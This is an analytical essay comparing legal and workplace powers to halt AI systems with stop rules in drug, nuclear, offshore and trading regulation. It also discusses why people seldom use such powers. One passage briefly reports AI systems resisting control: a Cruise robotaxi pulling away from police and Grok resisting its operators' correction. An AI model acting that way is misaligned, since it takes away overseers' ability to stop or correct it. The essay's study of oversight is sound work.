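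The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is voluntary and contains nothing about halting a system. President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. It recommends "four layers of controls and audits": internal controls, an internal team, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a committee of the board. This resembles the three lines model with an outsider added. The signatories suggest that it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time. If Congress copied the accord as it stands, every large developer would have to employ people to find dangerous faults but would not have to let them stop the system.

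### Seven binding requirements among forty instruments

Perez examined forty laws, standards and corporate frameworks on AI and found binding requirements to stop in only seven. He counted rules that let a public authority order a halt, require a company to carry one out, or require it to build in the means to do so.

| Instrument | Who must or may act | When |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Overseers, deployers and providers; regulators over market access | A risk or a breach of the Act |
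| Korea's older informatisation act | The head of any central government agency, by a request the company must normally obey | Imminent harm to life or body |
| Korea's 2026 AI act | The science minister | After an investigation finds a breach |
| Vietnam's AI law | Developers and providers; state agencies | A serious incident |
| China's 2023 rules on generative AI | Providers; regulators | Illegal content; refusal to correct it |
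| China's 2026 rules on human-like AI | Providers; regulators | A major security threat; refusal to correct a breach |
| California's AI Transparency Act | The company that licensed out the system | A customer removes its ability to label AI content |

Such rules are more common than the figure of seven in forty suggests. Thirteen of the forty are similar state laws about companion chatbots, and another twelve are international texts, technical standards and corporate frameworks, most of which have no legal force. Almost half of the remaining fifteen national and regional instruments have a binding requirement.

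The details of the seven laws support Perez's broader argument that the law is thin. Only the EU, Vietnamese and older Korean laws provide a way to stop a system in operation. The others provide for suspending a service, revoking a licence or ordering a company to end a violation. In the provisions he reproduces, only the EU Act gives particular people inside a company the means to stop a system. The other six address companies or officials, so a Vietnamese developer that must suspend a system after a serious incident may still make its responder wait for the chief executive's approval.

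Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard, from 2022, has no legal force but is more specific about staff than most of the laws. It requires the company's developers to make sure overseers can understand "when and how to override, intervene, or interrupt the system". Developers must also describe how to turn features off and how long the change takes to reach every user. Perez notes that the standard assumes a system can be interrupted but does not require anyone to build that ability.

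His survey leaves out laws on older activities that now use AI, such as driving. That limit is reasonable for a study of AI law, but it excludes the kind of rule in which legislators have defined stop powers most carefully.

### How older rules write the power down

#### Drug factories

Section 211.22 of the US federal rules on drug manufacturing requires each manufacturer to have a quality control unit with "the responsibility and authority to approve or reject" ingredients, half-finished materials, packaging and finished drugs. The unit also reviews production records to check that staff have fully investigated any errors. A related rule requires the manufacturer to reject any product that fails its specification, so the unit must act when one does.

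The section gives no one else in the company the right to approve what the unit has rejected, so a factory manager who ships a rejected batch breaks the law, however senior he is. The unit also has authority over drugs that another company makes under contract, a situation similar to the retailer's with its rented model.

The section prevents managers from overruling the inspector but does not ban retaliation, so a manager might still make her job unpleasant. Her power is also closer to a veto over the release of each batch than to a power to halt production. She can prevent half-finished tablets from moving to the next stage, but the section does not expressly let her switch off the machine that makes them.

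#### Nuclear plants

Appendix B to Part 50 of the US nuclear regulations sets quality assurance requirements for equipment that prevents or limits accidents. Quality assurance staff must have "sufficient authority and organizational freedom" to identify problems, start or recommend solutions, and check that they work. They must report to a level of management that gives them enough "independence from cost and schedule when opposed to safety considerations".

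That phrase addresses a problem that the AI rules mostly don't cover. At OpenAI, for instance, the researchers who help decide whether to pause an experiment may want it to finish. Under a rule like Appendix B, the company would have to show that the people who check the experiment don't report to someone with a deadline.

The appendix contains no general right to stop work. Its clearest provision for stopping work is the hold point, a planned stage "beyond which work shall not proceed without the consent of its designated representative". If a plan requires an inspection before workers bury a pipe in concrete, they have to wait for the inspector's consent, even if nobody has found a fault.

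Outside hold points, quality assurance staff take disputes to management. The appendix gives them direct access to whichever level of management they need, but it has no procedure for cases where the manager disagrees with them. A separate rule, section 50.7, bars plants and their contractors from punishing employees who raise safety concerns or refuse to take part in practices they have identified to their employer as unlawful. An employee dismissed for this can ask the Labor Department for reinstatement and back pay.

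#### Offshore platforms

The US offshore rule is the most complete of these texts. The Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement introduced it in *Oil and Gas and Sulphur Operations in the Outer Continental Shelf* (2013), three years after the explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed eleven workers. The current version, eCFR's *Safety and Environmental Management Systems (SEMS)*, requires each operator to grant all personnel, including contractors, "the responsibility and authority, without fear of reprisal, to stop work" when an imminent danger exists.

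An imminent danger is anything that could reasonably be expected to cause death, serious physical harm or significant environmental harm. The worker's judgment has to be reasonable, even if it turns out to be wrong. A slow deterioration that might cause an accident next year would not normally meet the definition, so workers have to report it in another way.

Anyone who receives the order to stop "must comply with that direction immediately". The person in charge of the job then makes sure the crew stops in an orderly and safe way. Workers can therefore order a stop without knowing how to carry it out safely, so a welder, for example, doesn't need to know how to secure a well.

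Each platform also has one person with ultimate work authority, who makes the final decisions about its operations. When a worker calls a stop, the work must stop first, but it may resume once that person determines that the danger has passed or never existed. The operator must record the decision in writing. Everyone must always know who holds this authority, including when it changes hands. If several facilities work together, one person must hold it over the whole operation.

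Operators have to explain the right to every new worker and review it at safety meetings. An accredited outside firm leads an audit of the whole safety programme every three years. The individual's remedy is again the weak point. The regulator can fine an operator whose programme does not comply, but these sections don't provide compensation for a worker who loses their job after stopping work. Having the right also does not guarantee that workers will use it.

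#### Trading firms

Article 12 of the EU's Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires every investment firm that trades by algorithm to have a "kill functionality", which must let it "cancel immediately, as an emergency measure, any or all of its unexecuted orders". The firm must also be able to tell which algorithm and which trader, desk or client is responsible for each order. This lets whoever uses the kill functionality cancel one algorithm's orders and leave the rest in place.

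The firm holds this power, but another article of the same regulation requires that compliance officers, the assurance staff who check that the firm obeys the rules, have at all times either direct access to the kill function or direct contact with someone who has it. The regulation also requires automatic alerts within five seconds of the event they concern. It doesn't define an emergency or specify who may refuse or reverse a cancellation. Article 12 doesn't protect an officer who cancels good orders by mistake.

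A function for cancelling unexecuted orders would not have reversed the trades Knight Capital had already made on 1 August 2012, and the faulty server would have kept sending new orders until someone disconnected it. But a requirement to have that function would have made Knight decide beforehand who could cancel orders and how. Instead, Knight looked for the fault while its losses grew.

The regulation applies whether or not the algorithm uses AI. A bank in the EU that uses an AI agent to run its trading therefore already needs a kill function, years before the AI Act's rules on stop buttons apply to AI agents used in recruitment.

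### Comparing the AI rules with the older ones

| Rule | Who holds the power | What triggers it | Who may overrule it | What protects its user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Overseers whom the deployer appoints; the deployer itself must suspend use | The overseer's judgement; for the deployer, a reason to suspect a risk | Not specified | Protection for reporting breaches only |
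| California's SB 53 | Nobody | An incident triggers a report, not a halt | Not applicable | Protection for safety staff who report catastrophic danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Nobody | An incident triggers a report, not a halt | Not applicable | No provision specific to AI |
| Drug manufacturing | The quality control unit | A failed specification or an unresolved error | Nobody else may approve a rejected batch | Nothing in the section |
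| Nuclear quality assurance | Quality assurance staff, most clearly at hold points | A quality problem or a planned stage | Senior management, by implication | A ban on retaliation, with reinstatement |
| Offshore work | Everyone on the platform | Imminent danger | The person with ultimate work authority, after the stop | A guarantee against reprisal |
| Algorithmic trading in the EU | The firm; compliance staff need access or direct contact | An emergency, undefined | Not specified | Nothing in Article 12 |

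The AI Act is less specific than most of the older rules about who holds the power. A drug maker can't give the head of production the authority to reject a batch, but a deployer under the AI Act can choose any competent person as overseer, including the manager whose targets depend on the system. The offshore rule avoids this problem by giving everyone the power to stop work. It would be hard to copy in full because someone unfamiliar with an AI evaluation may be unable to tell an attack from the agents' assigned task, whereas a welder can often see or smell the danger. The trading rule probably suits AI companies better, since it guarantees specialist staff a connection to the switch at all hours.

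SB 53 and the RAISE Act define dangerous incidents fairly precisely but only require companies to report them. Article 14 provides for a halt but leaves the overseer to decide when one is necessary. A company could combine the two approaches in its own policy by requiring the on-call responder to stop the system when there are signs of an incident the company would have to report.

The largest difference concerns **who may overrule a halt**. On an offshore platform, any dispute about a halt takes place after work has stopped. The AI Act doesn't prevent a manager from overruling an overseer before her halt takes effect, while the recruitment agent goes on rejecting applicants. There is a case for this flexibility, since stopping an AI system in a hospital or a power grid could do harm, and a manager may know of a risk that the overseer doesn't. But an abrupt stop can be dangerous on a drilling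 rig too, and the offshore rule deals with this by requiring an orderly stop, without letting anyone refuse one.

**Protection for the person who stops the system** is patchy everywhere, and only the offshore text protects the act of stopping itself. A safety researcher in California who tells her manager that a model poses a catastrophic danger can rely on SB 53 if the company punishes her for it. If she halts the model without reporting the danger, she may not be protected, because the law covers only what an employee discloses, so it would be safer for her to send the warning at the same time.

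## Why are running systems so seldom stopped by those who could stop them?

In most reported cases of harm by an AI system, nobody stops the system while it is doing the harm. Perez analysed 1,213 incidents in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI systems, and found that in 972 of them, or 80 per cent, the system kept running or the harm ran its course. In only some of these cases did somebody have the means to stop the system and not use it. Studies of refineries, hospitals and repair crews show in some detail why people in that position hold back.

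### What 1,213 incidents show

Perez started with 1,480 incidents from 2003 to 2026. He used 80 of them to develop his questions, then applied the questions to the other 1,400. He asked whether the AI system was central to the harm and what, if anything, stopped it. If nothing did, he asked whether anyone could have stopped it and what was missing. He dropped 187 incidents in which the AI was incidental.

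Two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, each answered the questions for every incident without access to the other's answers. Perez settled their disagreements by rules he had registered before applying them to the whole set, and he decided some of the hardest cases himself.

The system was stopped in 241 incidents. Companies and other private bodies made the decision in 76 of them, government agencies ordered the stop in 58, courts ordered it in 41, and platforms or cloud providers cut off the system in 34. A technical cut-off inside the system, the closest equivalent to a kill switch, stopped it in only 32.

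Perez divides the other 972 incidents into two groups. In 340, somebody could have stopped the system but didn't. In 632, a stop was possible in principle, but people lacked either the technology or the legal or institutional authority to use existing technology. His example of missing authority is COMPAS, software that US courts have used to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Critics documented its errors and racial skew, but the courts had adopted it without setting up any body to review or suspend it.

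| Among the 632 incidents | Authority was missing | Technology was missing | Share missing authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic harm | 128 | 11 | 92% |
| Harm to society | 129 | 14 | 90% |
| Harm through information | 236 | 50 | 83% |
| Physical harm | 13 | 51 | 20% |
| Systems that are not agents | 467 | 71 | 87% |
| Systems that assist a human decision | 34 | 25 | 58% |
| Autonomous agents | 5 | 30 | 14% |

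The last row is less alarming for companies that run AI agents than it looks. It covers only 35 incidents, and of the 30 in which the technology was missing, 23 involved vehicles or robots and six involved software agents. A self-driving car that fails to see a lorry needs a better sensor before anyone can stop it in time, but the furniture retailer can stop its refund agent by revoking a payment key.

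The 340 incidents in which people left an available stop unused matter more for assurance staff. People used the stop in about 240 others, so they used it roughly two times in five. However, the people who could have acted include regulators, courts and cloud providers, and Perez's totals don't show how many worked for the company concerned.

Resistance by the systems explains almost none of the failures to stop them. Perez found two cases of it among the 1,213 incidents: a Cruise robotaxi that pulled away from a police officer in 2022, and the chatbot Grok, which in 2025 resisted its operators' first attempts to correct it. Stops were more common for autonomous agents (32 per cent of incidents) than for systems that are not agents (18 per cent). Perez can't tell whether this is because people are warier of autonomous systems or because those systems pose greater risks.

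### How far to trust the coding

The two language models agreed on what stopped a system in 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether anyone could have stopped it in only 60 per cent. They would have agreed on some of these by luck. Cohen's kappa, a standard measure of agreement between coders, corrects for that:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the share of cases on which the coders agreed and p_e is the share on which chance alone would have made them agree. For the question of whether a stop was possible, κ was 0.32, which implies that chance would have produced agreement in about 41 per cent of incidents. The models did better than that, but not by much, so the split between 340 unused stops and 632 missing ones is only approximate.

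The models can also make the same mistake. Perez re-examined 24 incidents they had agreed on and changed his coding of five. He deliberately chose harder cases, so the error rate for the whole set is probably lower.

Some of his own rules are debatable too. He classed deepfakes and similar content as cases of missing authority, which raises the share of legal gaps. He also does not count a withdrawal as a stop if the harm is already complete. He therefore recorded no stop when a security robot collided with a small child at a shopping mall in 2016, although the mall docked its robots within days. Yet he recorded a stop when Uber suspended its self-driving tests in 2018 after one of its cars killed a pedestrian.

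The finding that most systems kept running is firmer. Perez's rules generally counted close cases as stops, and counting them the other way would raise the share of incidents without a stop to about 86 per cent. But the database covers only reported incidents. A responder who freezes an agent after three bad refunds does not make the news, so staff may stop far more faults than the database suggests.

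### What professionals believe about their own companies

A poll can reach companies whose failures never became public. ISACA's *Preview of AI Pulse Poll 2026* (2026) reports the answers of more than 3,400 people around the world who work in IT audit, governance, cybersecurity and related fields. Of these, 56 per cent did not know how quickly they could halt an AI system if a security incident required it, 32 per cent believed they could do it within an hour, and 7 per cent thought it would take longer. Only 12 per cent said their organisation had a documented and regularly tested process for shutting down or overriding its AI systems.

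The poll recorded what respondents believe and did not time any halts. Some of the 56 per cent may have a colleague who knows the answer exactly, and some of the 32 per cent may never have tried to halt a system. An auditor with no role in incidents has less reason to know than an on-call responder, and halting a chatbot may be much easier than halting agents with access to payments. ISACA also sells courses and credentials in AI audit and security, so it benefits if companies feel unprepared.

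The 12 per cent figure is more useful because it concerns something a company either does or doesn't do. But a tested process shows only that staff can stop a system, not that they would.

### A refinery where everyone could stop the work

On 6 August 2012, a pipe leaked flammable fluid in the crude oil unit of Chevron's refinery in Richmond, California. Chevron's policy gave everyone the authority to stop unsafe work, but nobody used it to shut the unit down, even while workers removed insulation from the leaking pipe. The pipe then ruptured, and the fire endangered 19 workers and led more than 15,000 residents to seek medical attention, according to *CSB Board Approves Chevron Refinery Final Report with a Unanimous Vote* (2015), an announcement by the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

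The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *Chevron Richmond Refinery Investigation Report* (2015) found that some of those present felt uneasy and recommended a shutdown but left the decision to the managers on the scene. One employee gave an opinion, then "walked away because I let the head operator handle the decisions". Another asked whether the team should stop and rethink the job. A manager replied that it was an emergency and the work had to be done at once. Everyone else seemed to agree, and the employee gave up: "I don't want to take any flack for stopping the job myself".

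People at this refinery had successfully used the same authority to stop jobs when someone skipped a step in a procedure, worked in unsafe weather or lacked protective equipment. Each of those stops affected one task and concerned a visible breach of a rule. Shutting down the crude unit would have halted a large part of the refinery's business, and the people present disagreed about where the leak was. Similarly, the retailer's responders might freeze a single refund agent without hesitation but never ask for all fifty to stop.

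Chevron agreed with several of the board's findings but said the board had misrepresented the refinery's safety culture, citing surveys in which employees and contractors felt supported (Insurance Journal, 2015). East Bay Express' *Chevron Management Failures Led to Massive August 2012 Explosion in Richmond* mentions surveys in which workers were reluctant to use their stop authority. Both could be true, since an employee can feel well supported and still not want to be responsible for shutting down the crude unit.

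The reluctance extends beyond Chevron. The board cites a consultancy's 2010 study of 2,600 workers, mostly in oil and gas services, which found that they directly intervened in only 39 per cent of the unsafe acts they saw. They worried the other person would become angry or defensive, and doubted they could stop the work effectively.

### Pressure to get the work done

In 1999, a fire killed four people at Tosco's Avon refinery in California. Tosco's managers said afterwards that the workers had the authority to stop the job and should have used it. The Chemical Safety Board considered good planning a better protection. By the time a worker thinks of stopping, contractors and equipment are already in place, and idling them can be expensive.

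Production pressure affects people who care about safety as well as those who don't. *We can stop work, but then nothing gets done* (Weber, MacGregor and colleagues, 2018) concluded from focus groups that stopping work depends on more than a worker's willingness. As the title suggests, a worker who stops a job usually leaves it undone.

Workers at one water company stopped jobs so routinely that they hardly thought of it as a safety decision. *Deciding to stop work or deciding how work is done?* (Havinga, Bancroft and Rae, 2021) describes how a researcher spent three months at the company and rode with six repair crews. On more than half of the days he observed, a crew stopped at least one job. Workers who went out alone handed over all or part of almost half their jobs. They called the scheduling desk and described what the job needed, and schedulers found a crew with more people or better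 tools.

Crews didn't have to persuade anyone that they were right to stop. New workers traded advice about which jobs to hand over, and learning to judge this was part of becoming good at the work. Stopping was harder when a household had no water, when the crew had already dug a hole in the street, or when no other crew was free. If the job was urgent and nobody could take over, the crew carried on.

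Havinga and colleagues therefore suggest giving workers another way to get the job done that they can arrange themselves. At the retailer, the responder could have a button that sends an agent's open refunds to a rota of clerks. She could then stop the agent and customers would still get their money. If the rota is empty at weekends, she will probably feel the same pressure as a repair crew with no replacement.

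This is good evidence of how people behave when stopping is easy, because the researcher watched them at work. It is weaker evidence that another company could copy the result, because many of the handovers were for convenience, such as when a job would outlast the shift, and nobody compared the company before and after a change.

#### Toyota's cord

Toyota makes stopping less disruptive in a different way. When a worker pulls the cord, a numbered lamp lights to call the supervisor, and the line stops at the next "fixed position", the end of one complete job, according to the 1992 Toyota booklet quoted in Lean Blog's *What Toyota’s 1992 Booklet Says About Stopping the Line* (2026). The usual story, that any worker can pull a cord and stop the factory, omits the call to the supervisor. Lean Blog's *Thirty Years Later, “Keep the Line Running” Is Still the Message* (2026) explains that the line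 doesn't stop at all if the worker and the leader can solve the problem before the car reaches that position.

A worker who is unsure can pull the cord and get help with almost no downside. If nobody solves the problem in time, the line stops without the worker having to ask again. It stops between jobs, which is a safe point for a car factory to stop.

Schifferes (2007) reported in the BBC article *The triumph of lean production* that workers at Toyota's plant in Georgetown, Kentucky, pulled the cord 2,000 times a week. When one worker pulled it over a seatbelt fitting, five colleagues gathered and fixed the problem. Workers at a new Ford truck plant in Michigan pulled it only twice a week, which Schifferes blamed on generations of mistrust between workers and managers. Lean Blog (2007) treats the contrast as a measure of trust.

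The numbers come from a news report, not a study. The plants may have differed in size, the cars they built or what they counted as a pull, and a plant with fewer faults would need fewer pulls. But a thousandfold difference is hard to explain by size or quality alone. Both plants had the cord, so installing one is not enough to make people pull it.

A refund agent could work in a similar way. When a reviewer flags it, the agent would finish its current refund and a supervisor would have five minutes to respond. If the supervisor didn't clear the flag, the agent would take no new cases. At two actions a minute, it would complete at most ten actions in those five minutes, which is tolerable for small overpayments but not for leaked addresses.

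### Fear of reprisal

Hospitals have collected a good deal of evidence on why staff keep quiet about problems. *Development of a theoretical framework of factors affecting patient safety incident reporting*, a review of 110 articles, counted 748 mentions of barriers to reporting. Fear of adverse consequences was the most common, with 161 mentions. Many of these were general, but 30 concerned lawsuits, 24 blame and ten damage to a career. The count measures how often authors mentioned each barrier, not how many reports it prevented. Reporting a problem is also easier than stopping a system, because a report doesn't interrupt anyone's work.

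Workers who are easy to replace have more to fear. In *A qualitative investigation of Hispanic construction worker perspectives*, workers said they kept quiet about ladders and other hazards because a supervisor might fire them or not call them back. One had worked for three days with an injured hand after his supervisor threatened to replace him. Responders at an AI company usually have better job prospects, but an hourly contractor who reviews an agent's output may not.

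SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, passes on the advice that workers given authority to stop a job must be immune from all negative repercussions for using it. It also reports that workers hold back because they are new, feel intimidated or give in to colleagues who have always done the job a certain way. A promise of immunity helps with intimidation but does little for a new employee who isn't sure what normal work looks like.

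Workers may trust what they have seen happen to colleagues more than a written policy. Operators at the water company knew that people had stopped work because they were tired, and that the company had listened and not punished them. One operator told the researcher, "Stopping when you don't feel safe is actually how we do things". The researcher also heard the company's official safety slogan dismissed as "just a thing that people say". This field evidence suggests that protecting workers from punishment makes them more willing to stop, though the study didn't separate this effect from that of easy handovers.

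A written policy can make the worker's position worse. Havinga and colleagues point out that companies often ask workers to sign a pledge to stop unsafe work, which lets management hold them responsible if an accident happens. Tosco's managers argued much the same after their fire. If the retailer tells its responders that anyone may halt the agents, it shouldn't later use that right to blame a leak on whoever was on duty.

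### Dependence on the manager under review

Dismissal is the most visible form of reprisal, but managers can also punish staff in less obvious ways. An employee interviewed for *Breaking the silence*, a study of mistreatment at work, described a colleague who had reported verbal abuse by their supervisor. Nothing happened to the supervisor, but the colleague's small mistakes began to appear in the records, their performance rating fell, and a promotion went to someone else. The employee said that nobody reports anything after that.

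These complaints concerned abuse, not dangerous equipment, but a supervisor can retaliate in the same ways in either case. Suppose the head of customer support writes the annual appraisal of the reviewer who checks her AI refund agent. If he stops the agent three times in December, she can write that he lacks commercial judgement. He would find it very hard to prove that she was punishing him, and a policy against retaliation might never apply.

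Pay can bias assurance staff even when nobody threatens them. If a reviewer's bonus depends on how many refunds an AI agent completes, each halt costs the reviewer money. Rosenbacke and colleagues therefore want decisions to be challenged by people whose pay and promotion do not depend on those decisions going through.

Budgets raise a similar problem. If every halt counts against customer support's targets, even a reasonable head of support has a reason to resist halts. The retailer could pay for halts, including the wages of the clerks who take over, from a central safety budget. This is a sensible precaution, but the case for separate pay and budgets rests on reasoning about incentives. None of these studies measured whether people halt systems more often after a company makes the change.

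### Decisions that nobody owns

A right to stop a system can go unused even when everyone has it. Early on 27 February 2026, a man fell on an escalator at a station near Boston, and his shirt tightened around his throat. As Perez recounts, riders passed him for more than twenty minutes without anyone pressing the marked stop button. Even the two riders who tried to help, pulling at him briefly before moving on, didn't use it. He died ten days later. Perez also cites a study in which at least one bystander intervened in nine of ten public conflicts, so the riders' failure to press the button shouldn't be taken as evidence that crowds don't care.

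Among employees, the uncertainty is more often about whose decision it is. In ISACA's global poll, as in its European one, one in five respondents did not know who would be responsible if an AI system caused harm. The largest group, 28 per cent, named the board or executives, who are unlikely to be monitoring an agent overnight. It is also unclear who at OpenAI let the evaluation continue on 27 June.

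Years before the leak at Chevron's refinery, the company's own experts had recommended inspecting every component of pipes like the one that failed, because some sections could corrode much faster than others. No senior manager was responsible for making sure this happened. Inspectors and metallurgists, who controlled neither the budget nor the decision, had to persuade the refinery's management themselves, which most had never had to do before.

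The refinery also tracked 26 safety and reliability indicators and considered them in its leaders' performance reviews. The indicators included overdue inspections, overdue training and equipment availability, but not whether the refinery had followed its experts' recommendations, so a manager could score well even if the recommendation was never carried out.

The investigators' account makes a strong case for naming an owner, but it was written with hindsight. Staff could have asked the unit's manager for an exception to the planning rules, but nobody did, and the investigators could not say whether asking would have got the pipe replaced. The water company provides some positive evidence, because every crew there knew that the scheduling desk would take over any job the crew stopped. The retailer's night-shift contact sheet should likewise name someone who can both order the wider halt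 and deal with the customers it affects.

### Demands for proof

The people who want to stop a system often have incomplete evidence, and better evidence may be available only after they stop it. Chevron's planning rules created this problem. Planners decided what work to do during each scheduled shutdown, and they generally refused requests that lacked hard data from the equipment, even requests to collect that data.

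In 2002, an inspector found corrosion in the section of pipe that later ruptured. The spot was not an official measuring point, so the finding went into written notes, not the main database. Before the 2007 shutdown, he recommended replacing the pipe. The planners looked at the database, which held readings only from parts that corroded more slowly, and concluded that the replacement could wait. Staff recommended it again before the 2011 shutdown and got the same answer. During that shutdown, workers found a neighbouring pipe so thin that they had to replace part of it immediately, but Chevron did not replace the rest of the line. After 2002, nobody inspected the section that ruptured.

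After the fire, Chevron checked all 4,600 similar components in the unit and found four that were corroding faster than the pipe around them. Chevron could have found the missing evidence before the fire, but only by paying for the checks without knowing what they would show.

A responder may suspect that refund agents are copying addresses, but the head of customer support wants proof before stopping them. The proof is in logs that will take an hour to read. If the head of customer support lets the agents run during that hour, he or she is acting as if the responder were wrong.

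The Chemical Safety Board recommends setting the criteria for stopping in advance, so that people in an emergency only have to decide whether the situation meets them. Chevron has since written a protocol for leaks. The board thought this protocol could take some pressure off individuals, but did not test whether it does. OpenAI's 30-minute rule likewise sets criteria in advance for severe alerts.

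Rules of this kind seem to work in some hospitals. Staff interviewed in Romania for *Ethical, Medicolegal, and Organisational Pressures Shape Patient Safety at Hospital Interfaces* described informal stop rules that let them interrupt work without a long argument. An intensive care nurse would stop and ask for confirmation if a label didn't match a chart or a wristband didn't match a patient. Laboratory staff withdrew samples when the labels didn't match the register. Each stop caused a delay, but staff thought that was better than carrying on in silence. These are people's own accounts of errors they prevented, and the rules varied between departments, so nobody knows how often the rules failed.

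The water company's checklists were much less effective. They implied that a crew should stop if it couldn't meet a requirement, but the researcher saw this happen only once, when a job beside a railway required a rail observer. That crew stopped because the company could send one. Crews considered some other items impossible for anyone to meet, so the next crew would have faced the same conditions.

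In both the hospital and the railway job, the person who stopped knew what would resolve the problem. The nurse could confirm the patient's identity, and the crew could get its observer. A stop rule for AI agents should therefore specify what staff will check and who will check it. "Stop if the agent behaves suspiciously" gives the responder little help, but she would know when to act and what happens next with a rule such as "Stop if an agent opens more than three records per refund, and have the night engineer compare its instructions with yesterday's."

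### Who pays for a false alarm

A company and its employee can weigh the same doubtful alert quite differently. Let p be the probability that an alert is real. Suppose that stopping the system over a false alarm costs C, and letting a real fault run costs H. On average, stopping is the cheaper choice when

p × H > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (C + H).

If needlessly stopping all fifty agents for an hour costs the retailer £2,000 and letting a leak run for an hour costs it £38,000, the retailer should stop the agents whenever the alert has more than a 5 per cent chance of being real.

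The responder has her own values of C and H. Everyone will know she was responsible if she stops the agents for nothing, whereas several people share the blame if she lets a real leak run, and she can say that the evidence was unclear. If a needless stop therefore hurts her four times as much as a missed leak, then by the same formula she will wait until she is 80 per cent sure the leak is real. When the probability of a leak is between 5 and 80 per cent, the retailer would want her to stop the agents, but she would rather not.

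Protection from reprisal narrows this gap but may not close it. If it halves the harm she suffers from a false alarm, her threshold for stopping the agents falls only to 67 per cent. The retailer could also punish her for missing real leaks, but she might then stop the agents at the slightest sign of trouble or avoid night shifts altogether. A rule that makes stopping the default both frees her from defending a halt that the rule called for and requires her to explain why she let the agents run with an alert unresolved.

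Rosenbacke and colleagues add that a review after something goes wrong should judge the decision by what people knew at the time, not by how it turned out. They compare the effect of judging by results to a surgeon keeping his death rate low by refusing the sickest patients. A responder whose managers count her false alarms could similarly protect her record by stopping an agent only when she is certain.

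Executives can also accept delays in advance. *Use of Safety Stand-Down Initiatives to Reduce Hospital Harm Events* describes a hospital whose executives publicly committed to a six-to-nine-week safety effort, even if other projects had to wait. Staff who took part didn't have to justify that delay to their own managers. But this programme was planned, and a responder needs the same backing for an unplanned halt.

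### Remedies tried at work and remedies only recommended

None of this evidence comes from a trial with people who oversee AI agents. The table separates what researchers or reporters found in workplaces from what investigators and other writers only recommend.

| Remedy | Evidence from workplaces | What is still only advice or inference |
|---|---|---|
| Another way to finish the job | Frequent handovers at a water company | A rota of clerks behind an AI agent |
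| A call for help that becomes a stop | About 2,000 pulls a week at one Toyota plant | A similar delay for AI agents |
| Protection from reprisal | Water company workers had seen colleagues stop without punishment | Formal promises of immunity |
| Stopping as the default under doubt | Hospital staff describe errors they prevented; checklists rarely stopped repair crews | Leak protocols at refineries; OpenAI's 30-minute rule |
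| A named owner | A scheduling desk that took over stopped jobs | One accountable person for each halt |
| Separate pay and budget | None in these studies | Challengers whose pay does not depend on the decision |
| Training people to speak up | More willing to challenge superiors in training, with no proven gain in safety | Similar courses for responders |

Training has the most discouraging record. Airlines have long taught crews to challenge their captains, as part of wider courses in teamwork. Havinga and colleagues cite research in which some of these courses made people more willing to speak up during exercises, but report that the courses as a whole had not been found to improve safety. People who speak up in a classroom may not do so on a real shift with an impatient supervisor.

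Drills could have the same weakness. A drill that everyone expects shows whether the switch works and how long a halt takes, which more than half of ISACA's respondents could not say about their own systems. It doesn't show whether a responder would use the switch on a busy Saturday. To test that, a drill needs a realistic alert and a halt that delays real work.

Companies that run many agents could test the remedies, because they can repeat the same situation far more often than a refinery can. The retailer might tell its responders to expect false alerts at unpredictable times, then insert a realistic one each day for 80 days. On 40 days chosen at random, it would charge the cost of any halt to the central safety budget, and on the other 40 to customer support. If responders stopped the agents on 16 of the safety-budget days and 14 of the customer-support days, chance could easily explain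 the difference. If they stopped them on 26 and 16, the gap would be about 2.3 standard errors, fairly good evidence that the choice of budget affects whether people stop the agents.

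## When should a stop be automatic, and who may restart the system?

Responders need to know how much evidence justifies a halt, even if they have nothing to fear from a false alarm. If a company sets that threshold in advance, software can sometimes trigger the halt for them. Someone then has to decide when the system may run again.

### How likely does the danger have to be?

A halt is worth its cost when

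p × H > C,

where p is the probability that the alert is real, H is the further harm that a halt would prevent, and C is the cost of halting.

Suppose a wholesaler's AI agent pays suppliers' invoices, and one evening a monitor flags that it may be paying forged ones. If so, the agent will send out another $2 million by morning that the wholesaler can never recover. Suspending the agent overnight would cost $20,000 in late fees and overtime, so the halt is worthwhile if the alert has more than a 1 per cent chance of being real (20,000 ÷ 2,000,000). Even if 95 per cent of such alerts are false, the halt prevents $100,000 of harm on average, five times its cost.

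The earlier formula for the furniture retailer included the cost of a halt only when the alarm was false. The wholesaler pays the late fees whether or not the alarm is false, but this difference hardly matters when H is so much larger than C. The earlier formula would put the threshold at 0.99 per cent.

The threshold depends on the harm a halt can still prevent. If the agent has paid out $1.5 million of the $2 million by the time anyone reads the alert, a halt can save only $500,000, and the threshold rises to 4 per cent. Nobody can know p exactly for a new kind of alert, but a responder who puts it between 5 and 20 per cent can halt the agent, because that whole range is above the threshold.

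The answer can change when the halt itself hurts people. Suppose a hospital's AI system watches patients' readings overnight and calls a nurse when somebody gets worse. A monitor reports that an update may be sending some calls to the wrong ward. If the fault is real and lasts all night, it will seriously harm two patients on average. If the hospital switches the system off, nurses will have to check every patient by hand and will reach some late, and these delays will seriously harm an average of 0.2 patients a night. The threshold for stopping is now 10 per cent (0.2 ÷ 2). If the alert has a 5 per cent chance of being real, the hospital should leave the system running while an engineer checks where the calls are going.

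If the hospital could call in extra nurses, a halt might harm only 0.04 patients on average. The threshold would fall to 2 per cent, and the same alert would justify switching the system off. Perez's proposals for law include fallbacks that work without AI. Fallbacks like the extra nurses also make it reasonable to halt on weaker evidence, which is a further reason to have them.

### What repeated false alarms do to staff and users

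If the wholesaler halts its agent on every alert, it will make 19 unnecessary halts for each one that stops a real fraud. The twenty halts cost $400,000 and save $2 million, so the policy is worthwhile if the twentieth halt costs the same as the first and staff still take the alert seriously.

Both assumptions may fail. Suppliers who are repeatedly paid late may demand payment in advance. If that raises the cost of a halt to $150,000, the threshold rises to 7.5 per cent, and an alert that is real one time in twenty no longer justifies stopping the agent. The wholesaler's clerks may start paying urgent invoices from another account so that a halt can't delay them, and the monitor doesn't cover that account.

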